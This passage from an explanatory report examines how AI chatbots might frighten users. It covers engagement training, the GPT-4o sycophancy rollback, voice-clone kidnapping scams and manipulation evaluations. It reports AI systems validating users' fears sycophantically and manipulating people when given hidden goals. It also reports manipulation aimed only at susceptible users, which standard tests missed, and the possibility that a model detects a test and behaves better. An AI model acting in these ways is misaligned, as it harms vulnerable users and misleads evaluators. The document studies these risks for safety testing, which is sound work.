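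These are strong arguments against a model learning to cause full panic attacks in most of its users, but they are weaker against it learning to cause mild alarm followed by relief. A companion might say that a symptom deserves attention, ask a few questions and then say that all is well. The user would have a reason to stay and would leave feeling better, and each message might look like ordinary care. This would reinforce the reassurance cycle described in the previous section.

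Some evidence suggests that alarming people and then relieving them need not drive them away. The hint kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit. Users might not rate the pattern badly either, because Nie and colleagues found that people usually give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is being pleasant. They would then be approving of the relief, and the earlier alarm might not lower the rating.

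But the hint made people curious, and curiosity about a companion's secret may not affect people the way worry about their heart does. The experiment also used each tactic only once, so it cannot show whether people would tire of a repeated tactic or begin to distrust the companion.

Learning to alarm users and then relieve them is also technically difficult for a model, because training must credit the first message for a benefit that arrives several messages later. Meta's method optimised one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve. A model trained one reply at a time could still learn to alarm users, without learning to relieve them, if it was rewarded when they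 wrote back.

A reward for approval alone seems unlikely to teach a model to frighten people on purpose. A reward for session length or number of messages could plausibly teach it to cause mild worry in people who respond to it. These experiments did not test that prediction, because none included simulated users who stay longer when they are worried.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Training for approval can also lead to fear more simply, by teaching a chatbot to agree with people's fears, as ChatGPT reportedly did with Taka's fears about the bomb. OpenAI had a related problem with sycophancy in April 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April, and by the 27th the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous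 version the next day. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such validation could frighten someone who already suspects that a symptom is serious. OpenAI did not report any panic attacks, but it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause distress.

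The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably contributed because people sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

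The new model had done well in tests before release, and people in a small trial had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to rely on the test and trial results. As in the thumbs-up experiment, the tests had not covered the behaviour that the ratings helped to produce. But this change affected ordinary conversations with a great many people, who noticed it within days. A change that appeared with only 2% of users would probably have taken longer to find.

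### What companies say they train for

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users looked good. By contrast, in Meta's work on its AI characters, Nie and colleagues define their goal as improving engagement, with safety checks to screen out harmful replies.

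Long-term satisfaction is a better training target than the next thumbs-up for preventing sudden fear, since someone who had a panic attack because of a chatbot is unlikely to be pleased with it a month later. It protects less against dependence, since a person caught in the reassurance cycle may be satisfied with the chatbot for years. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward retention, or whether people keep coming back, which also risks encouraging dependence.

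Companies' stated aims are also limited evidence of how their models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should act, discourages sycophancy, but the company still released the April update. A written policy against frightening users could fail in the same way if nobody tested whether the model followed it.

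## How do people use AI to frighten others on purpose?

The clearest cases of people using AI to frighten others on purpose come from telephone fraud. A caller tells a parent that their son is in jail or their daughter has been kidnapped, and plays an AI-generated voice that sounds like the child's. People have also used AI-generated images to harass others. In all these cases a person directs the system, so intent is much easier to establish than when fear might come from training or product design.

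### The fake kidnapping call

On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro was at breakfast in Martinez, California, when a man called from a number she didn't know. She described the call in written testimony to a Senate committee, *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026). The man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard crying and an apology in a voice she was certain was her daughter's. The man said her daughter, Sarah, had witnessed a drug deal and a cartel boss wanted $20,000 for her.

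For the next five and a half hours, the man sent Del Mastro and her husband from shop to shop to wire money to Mexico. About four hours in, after they had sent $4,200, the voice came back and said sadly that she was sorry and loved her mother. A harsher man then took over, and the couple sent another $1,200. Finally, they heard that Sarah was waiting outside a supermarket. She was not there, so Del Mastro rang her, and she answered from work.

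Months later, Del Mastro told the committee that she was still "completely traumatized", according to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). Her testimony describes a panic attack that the caller staged, but it doesn't describe her having the symptoms of one herself. The caller's opening question may have prepared her to accept a voice distorted by sobbing, though his reason for asking it is unknown.

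It is also uncertain whether the voice was a clone. The witness list for the hearing, the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), describes Del Mastro as the victim of an "AI-Enabled Scam", but her written testimony never mentions AI. According to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026), the FBI says that criminals have faked kidnappings for at least two decades, so they were deceiving parents long before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. A parent who has just heard that her daughter is in danger may mistake a stranger's sobs for her daughter's.

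Other well-known cases also depend on what a parent heard. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), by a lawyer who spoke at the same hearing, describes the earliest case he knows of. In February 2020, a Pennsylvania attorney nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his "son" and stopped only because his real son called. Courthouse News reported that Jennifer DeStefano told senators in 2023 about a call in a voice exactly like her daughter's, while her daughter was away at a ski race.

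In April 2025 the attorney general of Washington, DC, warned of "a disturbing upward trend" in calls that used AI to impersonate relatives, businesses and officials. In November 2026 the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warned that callers can also make a call appear to come from a relative's saved number.

### What the figures count

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Fake family emergencies with cloned voices accounted for only a little over $5 million of this, according to the trade news site PPC Land, or about 0.6%. The complaints that mentioned AI made up about 4% of losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI, which totaled $20.87 billion according to *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters* (Winters, 2026).

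These figures are a poor measure of how often AI was used, because they depend on what victims believed. They may include people who wrongly think a voice was cloned, and they miss people who never suspected it. Surveys have the same problem. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. Ferraro cites an estimate by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, that 26% of UK residents had received a call with a cloned voice within a year. Of those people, 40% reported being scammed. Together, these percentages would mean that cloned voices had scammed about a tenth of UK residents in one year (0.26 × 0.40), which is hard to believe.

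Losses are also a poor measure of fear. The father in Pennsylvania paid nothing, so his fear would not affect the total. If each family that paid lost as much as the Del Mastros did, $5 million would represent about 930 families. Winters estimates that true losses from scams are 7 to 25 times the reported amount. If that applied here, between 6,500 and 23,000 families would have paid, and that range still excludes people who were terrified but didn't pay.

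It is unclear whether older people are more likely to be deceived. Ferraro cites a charity director's claim that they are five times more likely to lose money to a scam, but Gallup found no difference by age in how often people fall victim. According to AARP, which represents older Americans, older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million. This may be partly because they have more savings to lose.

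### Why fear helps the caller

A fake kidnapping fails as soon as the target reaches the supposed victim, so the caller has to delay that contact. Del Mastro could have phoned Sarah at any time that day, but checking the story seemed to put Sarah's life at risk. The man had told Del Mastro that she would never see her daughter again if she lost touch with him, and he asked what was happening whenever she went quiet.

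Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a worried parent has a 10% chance of checking during each ten-minute period. Five and a half hours contain 33 such periods, so the chance of never checking is 0.9^33, or about 3%. If fear and threats cut the chance per period to 1%, the chance of never checking rises to 0.99^33, or about 72%.

The caller therefore wants fear that lasts, and a full panic attack might get in the way. Del Mastro had to drive, queue, fill in transfer forms and photograph receipts. If she had mistaken a panic attack for a heart attack, she might have gone to hospital instead.

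A familiar voice also makes people less cautious. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, has found that people are more inclined to believe a voice whose timbre is like that of someone they know. She studies persuasion and consumer choice, so applying her finding to kidnapping calls is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. Impersonation can also work without frightening the victim. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong who had suspected fraud paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues he recognised.

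Other callers frighten people without imitating a relative. Ferraro describes fraudsters who pose as tax officials and say the police have a warrant for the target's arrest. The voice doesn't need to be familiar, because the target fears the caller's supposed authority.

### Harassment with generated images

The best-documented harassment case involves James Strahler, an Ohio man who targeted at least six women between late 2024 and mid-2025. The conservative site RedState (2026), citing the Justice Department, reports that he installed more than two dozen AI platforms and used over 100 web-based models to make explicit images and videos. He sent them to the women, their co-workers and their relatives. He pleaded guilty and became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent.

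Strahler received 15 years in prison. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* explains that his crimes involved real and AI-generated explicit images as well as threats of violence, so the sentence doesn't show how the law treats AI-generated images alone. The threats, which don't require AI, may have frightened the women more than the images did. But AI let him keep producing explicit images of women without having any real ones.

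These reports do not mention panic attacks. Months of harassment seem more likely to cause constant dread, because the target never knows when the next message will arrive or who else has received it. According to the alarm theory, this dread could make a panic attack more likely.

### Chatbots set up to distress someone

Someone could also write a chatbot's instructions so that it frightens a particular person. None of the prosecutions and official warnings described here involves such a chatbot, but this is only weak evidence that such chatbots are rare, because a victim sees only the character and may never learn who wrote its instructions. If a case did come to light, the person who wrote the instructions would be the obvious defendant, whether or not the company was also liable.

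Criminals use chatbots to write messages, but the best-documented ones make people feel loved rather than afraid. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the bureau's 2025 figures, puts losses from AI-assisted confidence and romance scams at $19 million. That total seems to include the $5 million lost to fake emergencies. If so, about $14 million came from other scams, many of which rely on affection and trust.

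### Flashing images and epilepsy

The closest precedent for digital content sent to cause a bodily reaction is an attack on someone with epilepsy. In December 2016, Kurt Eichenwald, a Newsweek journalist who had written about his epilepsy, received a tweet with a flashing animation and the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts." He had an eight-minute seizure. *Cybercrime Roundup* (Chambers, 2017) adds that he lost feeling in his left hand and had trouble speaking for several weeks.

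Investigators traced the account to John Rayne Rivello, a 29-year-old from Maryland, and found direct evidence of intent. According to IBTimes UK, messages from the account included "I know he has epilepsy" and a hope that the tweet would cause a seizure. Rivello's online storage held a copy of Eichenwald's Wikipedia page, altered to show a date of death.

Prosecutors had more trouble finding an offence that fitted. They first brought a federal cyberstalking charge but later dropped it. Rivello's lawyer had argued that the allegations did not amount to that crime, according to ABA Journal's *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure*. A Texas grand jury charged him with aggravated assault, and its indictment listed the tweet, the image file, an electronic device and his hands as a deadly weapon, as Roberts (2017) reported. In December 2019 a grand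 jury indicted him again for aggravated assault causing serious bodily injury, and Raw Story's *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty* (2019) reported that he was expected to plead guilty within days. The court postponed the hearing to the end of January. Eichenwald won a civil suit in September 2020, while the criminal case was still pending. The case is therefore a stronger precedent for charging someone who sends such an image than for convicting them.

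Britain created a specific offence of sending flashing images to harm people with epilepsy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, trolls had flooded the Epilepsy Society's profile with such images while Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for the charity. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures. The Epilepsy Society believes the resulting "Zach's Law" is the first of its kind in the world.

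The law is section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It applies to a person who sends flashing images without a reasonable excuse if both of these are true:

- The sender could reasonably foresee that someone with epilepsy would be among the viewers, or believed that a person they knew or suspected to have epilepsy might see the images.
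- The sender intended such a person to suffer harm, which the Act defines as a seizure, or alarm or distress.

The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone had a seizure, because the offence depends on what the sender intended. The law defines flashing images by the risk they carry, regardless of how they were made, so it covers AI-generated images. The company whose service carries the message does not count as its sender.

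Panic is harder to legislate for in this way. Flashing light can set off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy regardless of what they understand or believe. A frightening message generally has to mean something to its reader, and the same sentence may terrify one person and bore another. Parliament could define flashing images by the danger they pose to a known group, but no wording carries a comparable risk of panic for everyone with panic disorder. Proof is also easier with epilepsy, because other people can see a convulsive seizure and an expert can examine the image afterwards, whereas the evidence for a panic attack is largely what the person reports feeling.

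Other British offences cover fear without requiring a bodily reaction. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the same Act makes it a crime to send a message, knowing it is false, in order to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. It also covers threats if the sender intends the recipient to fear that the sender will carry them out, or is reckless about whether the recipient will fear this. A fake kidnapping would seem to fit either description, with or without a cloned voice.

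### What AI adds

AI has made realistic voices easy to produce. The security company McAfee, cited by Arshad, found in tests that three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker, though it is unclear how similar that would sound to a listener. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, examined six popular cloning products in 2025. Four let researchers clone a voice from public audio and relied on a ticked box as proof of consent.

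AI also lets scammers search leaked data and public posts to learn who is related to whom and who is travelling, according to Teresa Murray of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, quoted by ThreatRoundup. A kidnapping story is much more believable if the relative is away from home. Criminals could always do this research by hand, but it took time, so AI probably makes the most difference for targets who were not previously worth the effort.

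Persistence is a less certain advantage of AI. In Del Mastro's account, the voice she took for her daughter's spoke only twice, and the men made the threats themselves for hours. They earned $5,400 in five and a half hours, about $980 an hour, so a successful call was well worth their time. Automation would save them more time on calls that failed. Strahler's case shows more clearly how AI can help one person sustain a campaign against several others.

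The crime still needs a believable emergency, a way to collect money and a target who does not check. Winters compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning, and says it is not the only cause of scams. That seems right, but the rise in reported losses since 2023 is poor evidence of how much AI contributed. Losses had already nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021, before today's chatbots and cheap voice clones.

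These cases also provide no evidence that AI makes panic attacks more likely than an ordinary threat would. A cloned voice may persuade more people that the danger is real, but someone fooled by a human actor may be just as afraid. The calls don't use sensors to adjust to the target's fear, though a caller can hear it in the target's voice.

### How targets can protect themselves

The most reliable check is to contact the relative. The Tennessee bureau advises people to hang up without paying and call their relative themselves. They should use a number they already have, because the name on the screen can be false. This works however good the clone is. Contact with the real child ended both the Del Mastro and Pennsylvania frauds, though too late for the Del Mastros.

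Hanging up is hard when a caller says a child will die as a result, but a second person can call the relative from another phone. As she left the house, Del Mastro mouthed to her husband that their daughter had been kidnapped. If he had called Sarah then, the fraud might have ended within minutes. If the relative doesn't answer, someone at their workplace or school may know where they are, and the police can help if nobody can find them.

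Hyun recommends that families agree on a secret code word. A scammer who cloned a relative's voice from public recordings would not know it, provided the family has never posted it or chosen something guessable, such as a pet's name. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works under stress. A frightened parent may forget to ask, and a caller can claim that the victim is too upset to answer. A relative in a real emergency may also forget the word, so failure to give it is a reason to check further but does not prove fraud.

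Voice-cloning companies could make the crime harder. Consumer Reports (2025) suggests that they should require speakers to read a consent statement aloud and should collect identifying information from customers. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked four of these companies what they were doing to prevent scams, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Biometric Update (2026) describes a Senate bill aimed at fraud by digital impersonation. Neither Hassan's questions nor the bill would stop a criminal who used software outside the reach of American law.

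Delaying cash payouts would work against human impersonators as well as voice clones. The Del Mastros discovered the fraud the same afternoon, but their transfers could be collected almost immediately, so even a one-day hold could have saved most or all of their money. A hold would also delay money for people in real emergencies, so a shorter one for first-time recipients might be a better compromise.

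One phone call can't end a campaign of harassment, but saving the messages, with their dates and the accounts that sent them, gives the police something to trace, as they did in Rivello's case. People with photosensitive epilepsy can also turn off autoplay for animations, which prevents some attacks without their having to recognise a dangerous image first.

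## How can a model be tested for this without harming anyone?

Researchers can measure how often a model produces frightening replies without exposing real users to them, by having another model or a researcher play the user. Measuring how those replies affect people is much harder, because it requires human participants, and the people most likely to panic are the ones researchers have the strongest duty to protect.

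### Why researchers cannot test it directly

The most direct test would let a chatbot alarm half of a large group of volunteers for a month and then count the panic attacks in each half. The experiment would need about 1,430 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, assuming the monthly rate of 1.6% from the pooled international surveys. If the rate did double, about 23 people would have an attack because of the experiment.

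Ethics committees approve some research that causes panic. Volunteers in carbon dioxide tests know what they will inhale, the effects pass quickly, and trained staff are in the room. But an alarming claim from a chatbot frightens people mostly because they believe it, so telling volunteers beforehand that it is false removes much of its effect. If researchers don't tell them, they are deceiving people about their health or safety, and some may go on worrying after they hear the truth. An honest consent form can also change the result, since Schmidt and Telch's accurate list of harmless sensations made fearful students report more symptoms.

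Avoiding all research on people also has a risk, because without supervised studies the first evidence of harm would come from the public. Companies already compare versions of their chatbots on users who never volunteered for an experiment, as Meta did in its week-long tests.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring propensity (how often a model makes alarming claims) separately from efficacy (how often those claims cause panic). A test of propensity alone would put nobody at risk, but it could misrepresent how dangerous a model is. Suppose one model makes alarming claims in 1% of conversations, and one in ten people who receive them panics. Another makes such claims in 10% of conversations, but only one recipient in 100 panics. Each model causes one panic attack per 1,000 conversations, yet the test would make the second look ten times as dangerous as the first.

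### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The largest study to measure both quantities is about persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, for example, they might say how far they supported live facial recognition by the police. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

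- **Told to manipulate:** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Given only a goal:** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. It also had orders not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** Participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to an AI.

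Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two food supplements.

The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the one being promoted. The percentages come from the study's counts.

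| Subject | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Both versions of the model beat the cards on policy and finance, and the small differences between them could have been due to chance. On health, only the version told to manipulate did better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's health safeguards made it duller to talk to, and participants did find it more repetitive on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries, so a model that passes a test in one place may not pass it elsewhere.

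To measure propensity, the researchers had a model judge look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging another group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version given only a goal, so a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation. Although the first rate was more than three times the second, there was no clear difference in how many people changed sides on policy, so propensity was a poor guide to efficacy.

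Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in such experiments is not defensible. They kept the stakes to a few dollars and invented the funds, supplements and charities. A review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. The final debriefing included a video and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been false. These precautions suit a false claim about a food supplement but might not be enough for someone who had believed for ten minutes that their heart was failing.

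### Why the result on fear is not reassuring

Appeals to fear were among the most common cues, but people changed their beliefs and behaviour less often in conversations that contained them. In the study, an appeal to fear means exaggerating a real danger or making one up, so a truthful warning would not count.

The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not fear, so the finding does not show that fear puts people off. The model may have turned to frightening arguments when people were already resisting. In an invented example, a model talks to 100 stubborn people, of whom 10% change sides whatever it does, and 100 open-minded people, of whom 60% do. It tries fear on 60 of the stubborn people and 20 of the open-minded ones. Of the 80 people who meet a fear appeal, 18 change sides, or 23%. Of the other 120, 52 do, or 43%. Fear seems to nearly halve persuasion, although it has no effect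 in this example.

The correlations are also exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

A person can reject an argument about facial recognition and still lie awake over it, so a model that fails to persuade people may still frighten them. Participants rated how helpful and enjoyable the conversation was, but the questionnaire had no question about fear. In the policy experiments, enjoyment averaged 4.1 out of 5 with both versions of the model. This suggests that few people were badly upset, and also that satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the extra manipulation.

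The study's setting was also very different from those in which panic is likely. It used only text, and the frightening claims were about matters such as railways and policing rather than the reader's body. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health and companionship among the subjects that still need testing.

### Tests that need no participants

#### DarkBench

The easiest kind of test to run is to send a model a fixed list of messages and score its replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 messages meant to draw out six kinds of "dark pattern", its term for design that works against the user's intentions. The 14 models tested, all now old, showed the targeted pattern in 48% of replies on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

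None of the six categories covers fear. The closest is "user retention", which appeared in 77% of replies, but it measures whether a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship. Its test messages come from people asking for company after a bad day, so a warm reply can count against the model, and a companion that frightened people into staying might well score better than a kind one.

DarkBench scores one reply at a time, so a chatbot that raised a worry in one message and relieved it five messages later could pass. A chatbot that behaved badly only with a few susceptible users could also pass. In Williams and colleagues' training experiment, the standard tests missed manipulation because it was aimed only at such users.

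#### Five models and a deluded user

Longer conversations can reveal more. Luke Nicholls, the psychologist who commented on Adam Hourican's case, led a comparison of five models by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. For the study, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team based Lee on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients.

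They then gave each model the same conversation, as though the model had written the chatbot's side, and added a new message from Lee. The models received all 116 turns, the first 50 or none. They tested twelve of Lee's new messages at all three lengths and four only after the full conversation. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour.

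| Model | Average risk (0–3) | Average safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 became safer with 50 turns of history, because they made it clear that Lee was ill. A short test would therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and GPT-5.2 look less safe.

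In one message close to the subject of panic, Lee says that his reflection is a malevolent being. With no earlier conversation, Grok confirmed that he was being haunted and gave him a ritual to perform. GPT-4o suggested a paranormal investigator. After the full conversation, Claude asked him to step away from the mirror and call someone. The scoring also separated agreeing with a delusion from adding to it, and Grok added to delusions much more than GPT-4o did. A test for panic needs to separate agreeing with a user's fear from supplying a new one in the same way.

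*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and using a script that adapted as it went along. The second criticism has limited force, since Lee's lines adapted only while the researcher was writing the history, and every model then received identical text. A bigger weakness is that the study simulates only one user, Lee, and bases almost every score on a single reply. The models also did not write the history themselves, so the study cannot show whether Claude would have reached such a point with him. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls says the better results are evidence that safer models are feasible, but that not all companies are making time for this kind of testing.

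#### Newer mental-health tests

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human role player with a language model. The simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or OCD, and one of six aims, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Nine chatbots took part in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots' behaviour was less worrying with other simulated users who had no vulnerability, so it depended at least partly on the user's vulnerability.

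The five vulnerabilities did not include panic disorder. Users with OCD, the closest of the five, received the least worrying replies, as did users who wanted reassurance. That may be good news, or the conversations, at ten turns, may have been too short for a reassurance cycle to appear.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful design for studying panic. Eighteen chatbots held 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, based on 106 situations written by clinicians. When a conversation reached a chosen point, such as an offer of help, the researchers copied it and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. Any later difference between the copies therefore came from that response or from chance.

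When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's refusal, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Telling the chatbots the user's age and asking them to put safety first cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the failure rate for self-harm stayed near 75%. A company that added a line about anxious users to its chatbot's hidden instructions could see similarly uneven results, so it would need to test each kind of failure separately.

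### How far to trust simulated users

Tests with simulated users can measure how likely a model is to try to provoke panic, but not whether its attempts would work on a person. A simulated user has no heartbeat to misread as a sign of danger, and its writing that its chest hurts is not a measurement of fear.

Simulated users may also give a misleading picture of how often a model manipulates people. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the rate of manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the version told to manipulate and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the version given only a goal. The researchers think real and simulated people behave differently in conversation, and they note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see its replies. In both settings the version told to manipulate produced far more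 cues, so simulated users may be better for comparing models than for estimating how often real people encounter the behaviour.

Some simulated users are designed to be hostile. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed theirs to plan messages that would make the model fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but real users rarely try to make a chatbot harm them.

Clinicians generally find the conversations believable. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians judged short exchanges clearly artificial in only 1% of 488 ratings. Mock and colleagues chose their simulator after clinicians compared two candidates without knowing which was which, but the clinicians compared only ten conversations. A believable message may still differ from what a real patient would send next. The man in Pan and colleagues' study mentioned his 30 blood-pressure readings only after he had a normal one,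 whereas a simulated user might have reported them at the start.

Real transcripts avoid this problem. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval from the chats of people who had reported psychological harm. The test gives a model part of a conversation and scores the model's next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when they received 350 more messages from earlier in the conversation. Because the user was talking to a different chatbot, the test cannot show what would have happened after the tested model's reply.

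Testers must also choose which version of a product to test. Most use the developer interface, which may lack the public app's hidden instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two and points out that researchers almost never test the app. If an AI companion has a voice and a pulse sensor, testing the model alone would miss much of what might frighten someone.

### How far to trust model judges

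Tens of thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so most of these studies use a model to judge them. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right about 94.8% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with lay raters only 57.3% of the time. The lay ratings were also unreliable. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they agreed slightly with the judge and not at all with the lay raters.

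Other studies found that agreement depends on what the judge is looking for. In DarkBench, three model judges agreed closely with human raters about harmful content, but on sycophancy one judge's agreement with the raters was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with a clinician's, while two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41 with each other. The judge therefore agreed with a clinician about as well as another clinician did, but clinicians do not agree much about what counts as worrying. Nicholls and colleagues had people score every reply because other research had found that model judges miss failures that experts notice.

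A judge model's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Akbulut and colleagues' figures for clear examples imply that their judge wrongly flagged about 5% of replies with no cue. If only 1% of a companion's replies were alarming, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 55 replies in every 1,000, and only nine of those flags would be correct. A person would have to read the flagged replies before anyone reported a rate.

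### A sketch of a test for panic

The design below combines parts of these studies into a proposed test for panic. It is not an existing test, and researchers would have to validate it before relying on its scores.

Each pair of simulated users would share the same age, medical history, sensation and question, but one would have high anxiety sensitivity and believe the sensation was dangerous, while the other would just be curious about it. If a chatbot alarmed the fearful user more often, that would be evidence that it was responding to vulnerability. Clinicians would write the cases and decide in advance what a good reply should contain. Some cases would describe real emergencies, because otherwise a chatbot could get a perfect score by never warning anyone.

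Each reply would receive four scores, and each score would have a matched control in which similar behaviour was justified.

| Score | What counts as a failure | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Invented threat | Claiming a danger that neither the conversation nor known facts support | The danger is real |
| Amplified symptom | Making a sensation seem more dangerous than clinicians judge it to be | The user has a warning sign that needs urgent care |
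| Withheld relief | Holding back a harmless explanation, or asking for another reading before giving it | The chatbot lacks information it needs |
| Obstructed exit | Using worry, guilt or a hint to keep someone who has said goodbye | The user is in danger and waiting for help |

The exit score would use the method from De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps. It should include goodbyes from both early and late in conversations, since people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

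Testers could copy a conversation, as Mock and colleagues did, to see how a chatbot handles reassurance. After the chatbot gives a good explanation, one copy of the user would accept it, another would ask again, and a third would try to leave. Some users would return on later days with the chatbot's memory switched on. Pan and colleagues call for "trajectory-level safety", which means judging support during and after panic, including when the panic returns, and not only within one conversation.

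The test would compare the product as sold with a version given a hidden goal of keeping people talking. If the second version alarmed more users, the company would know that this goal was dangerous even without an instruction to frighten them. Repeating the test during training would show whether alarming replies became more common as the reward took effect.

Choosing the right users to simulate matters more than running a huge number of conversations. Suppose a chatbot alarms half of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, and nobody else. A tester would need about 300 conversations with randomly chosen users for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, but only five if every simulated user belonged to that group. The tester has to guess which group that is, though, so the test should vary age, loneliness and past panic attacks as well as anxiety sensitivity.

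Two AI models from different companies would score the replies, and clinicians who did not know which product had written them would check all the flagged replies and a sample of the rest. Testers would report a rate and margin of error for each score, separately for fearful and calm users, because a single overall grade could hide the fact that a chatbot rarely lets users leave the conversation, even if it never invents threats.

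A low score would still not prove that a product was safe. The simulated users might differ from real ones in some way that matters, or the model might behave better because it had detected the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot showed that it recognised the audit, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it.

### What volunteers could safely add

Volunteers could help with much of this work without receiving an alarming message about themselves. People who have recovered from panic disorder could read transcripts from the simulated tests and rate how frightening they would have found them. They should be able to skip any transcript, since descriptions of symptoms alone can raise anxiety. Others could donate old chat logs and describe what they felt at the time. Nicholls and colleagues recommend studying chat logs because exposing vulnerable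 people to high-risk conversations is "ethically fraught".

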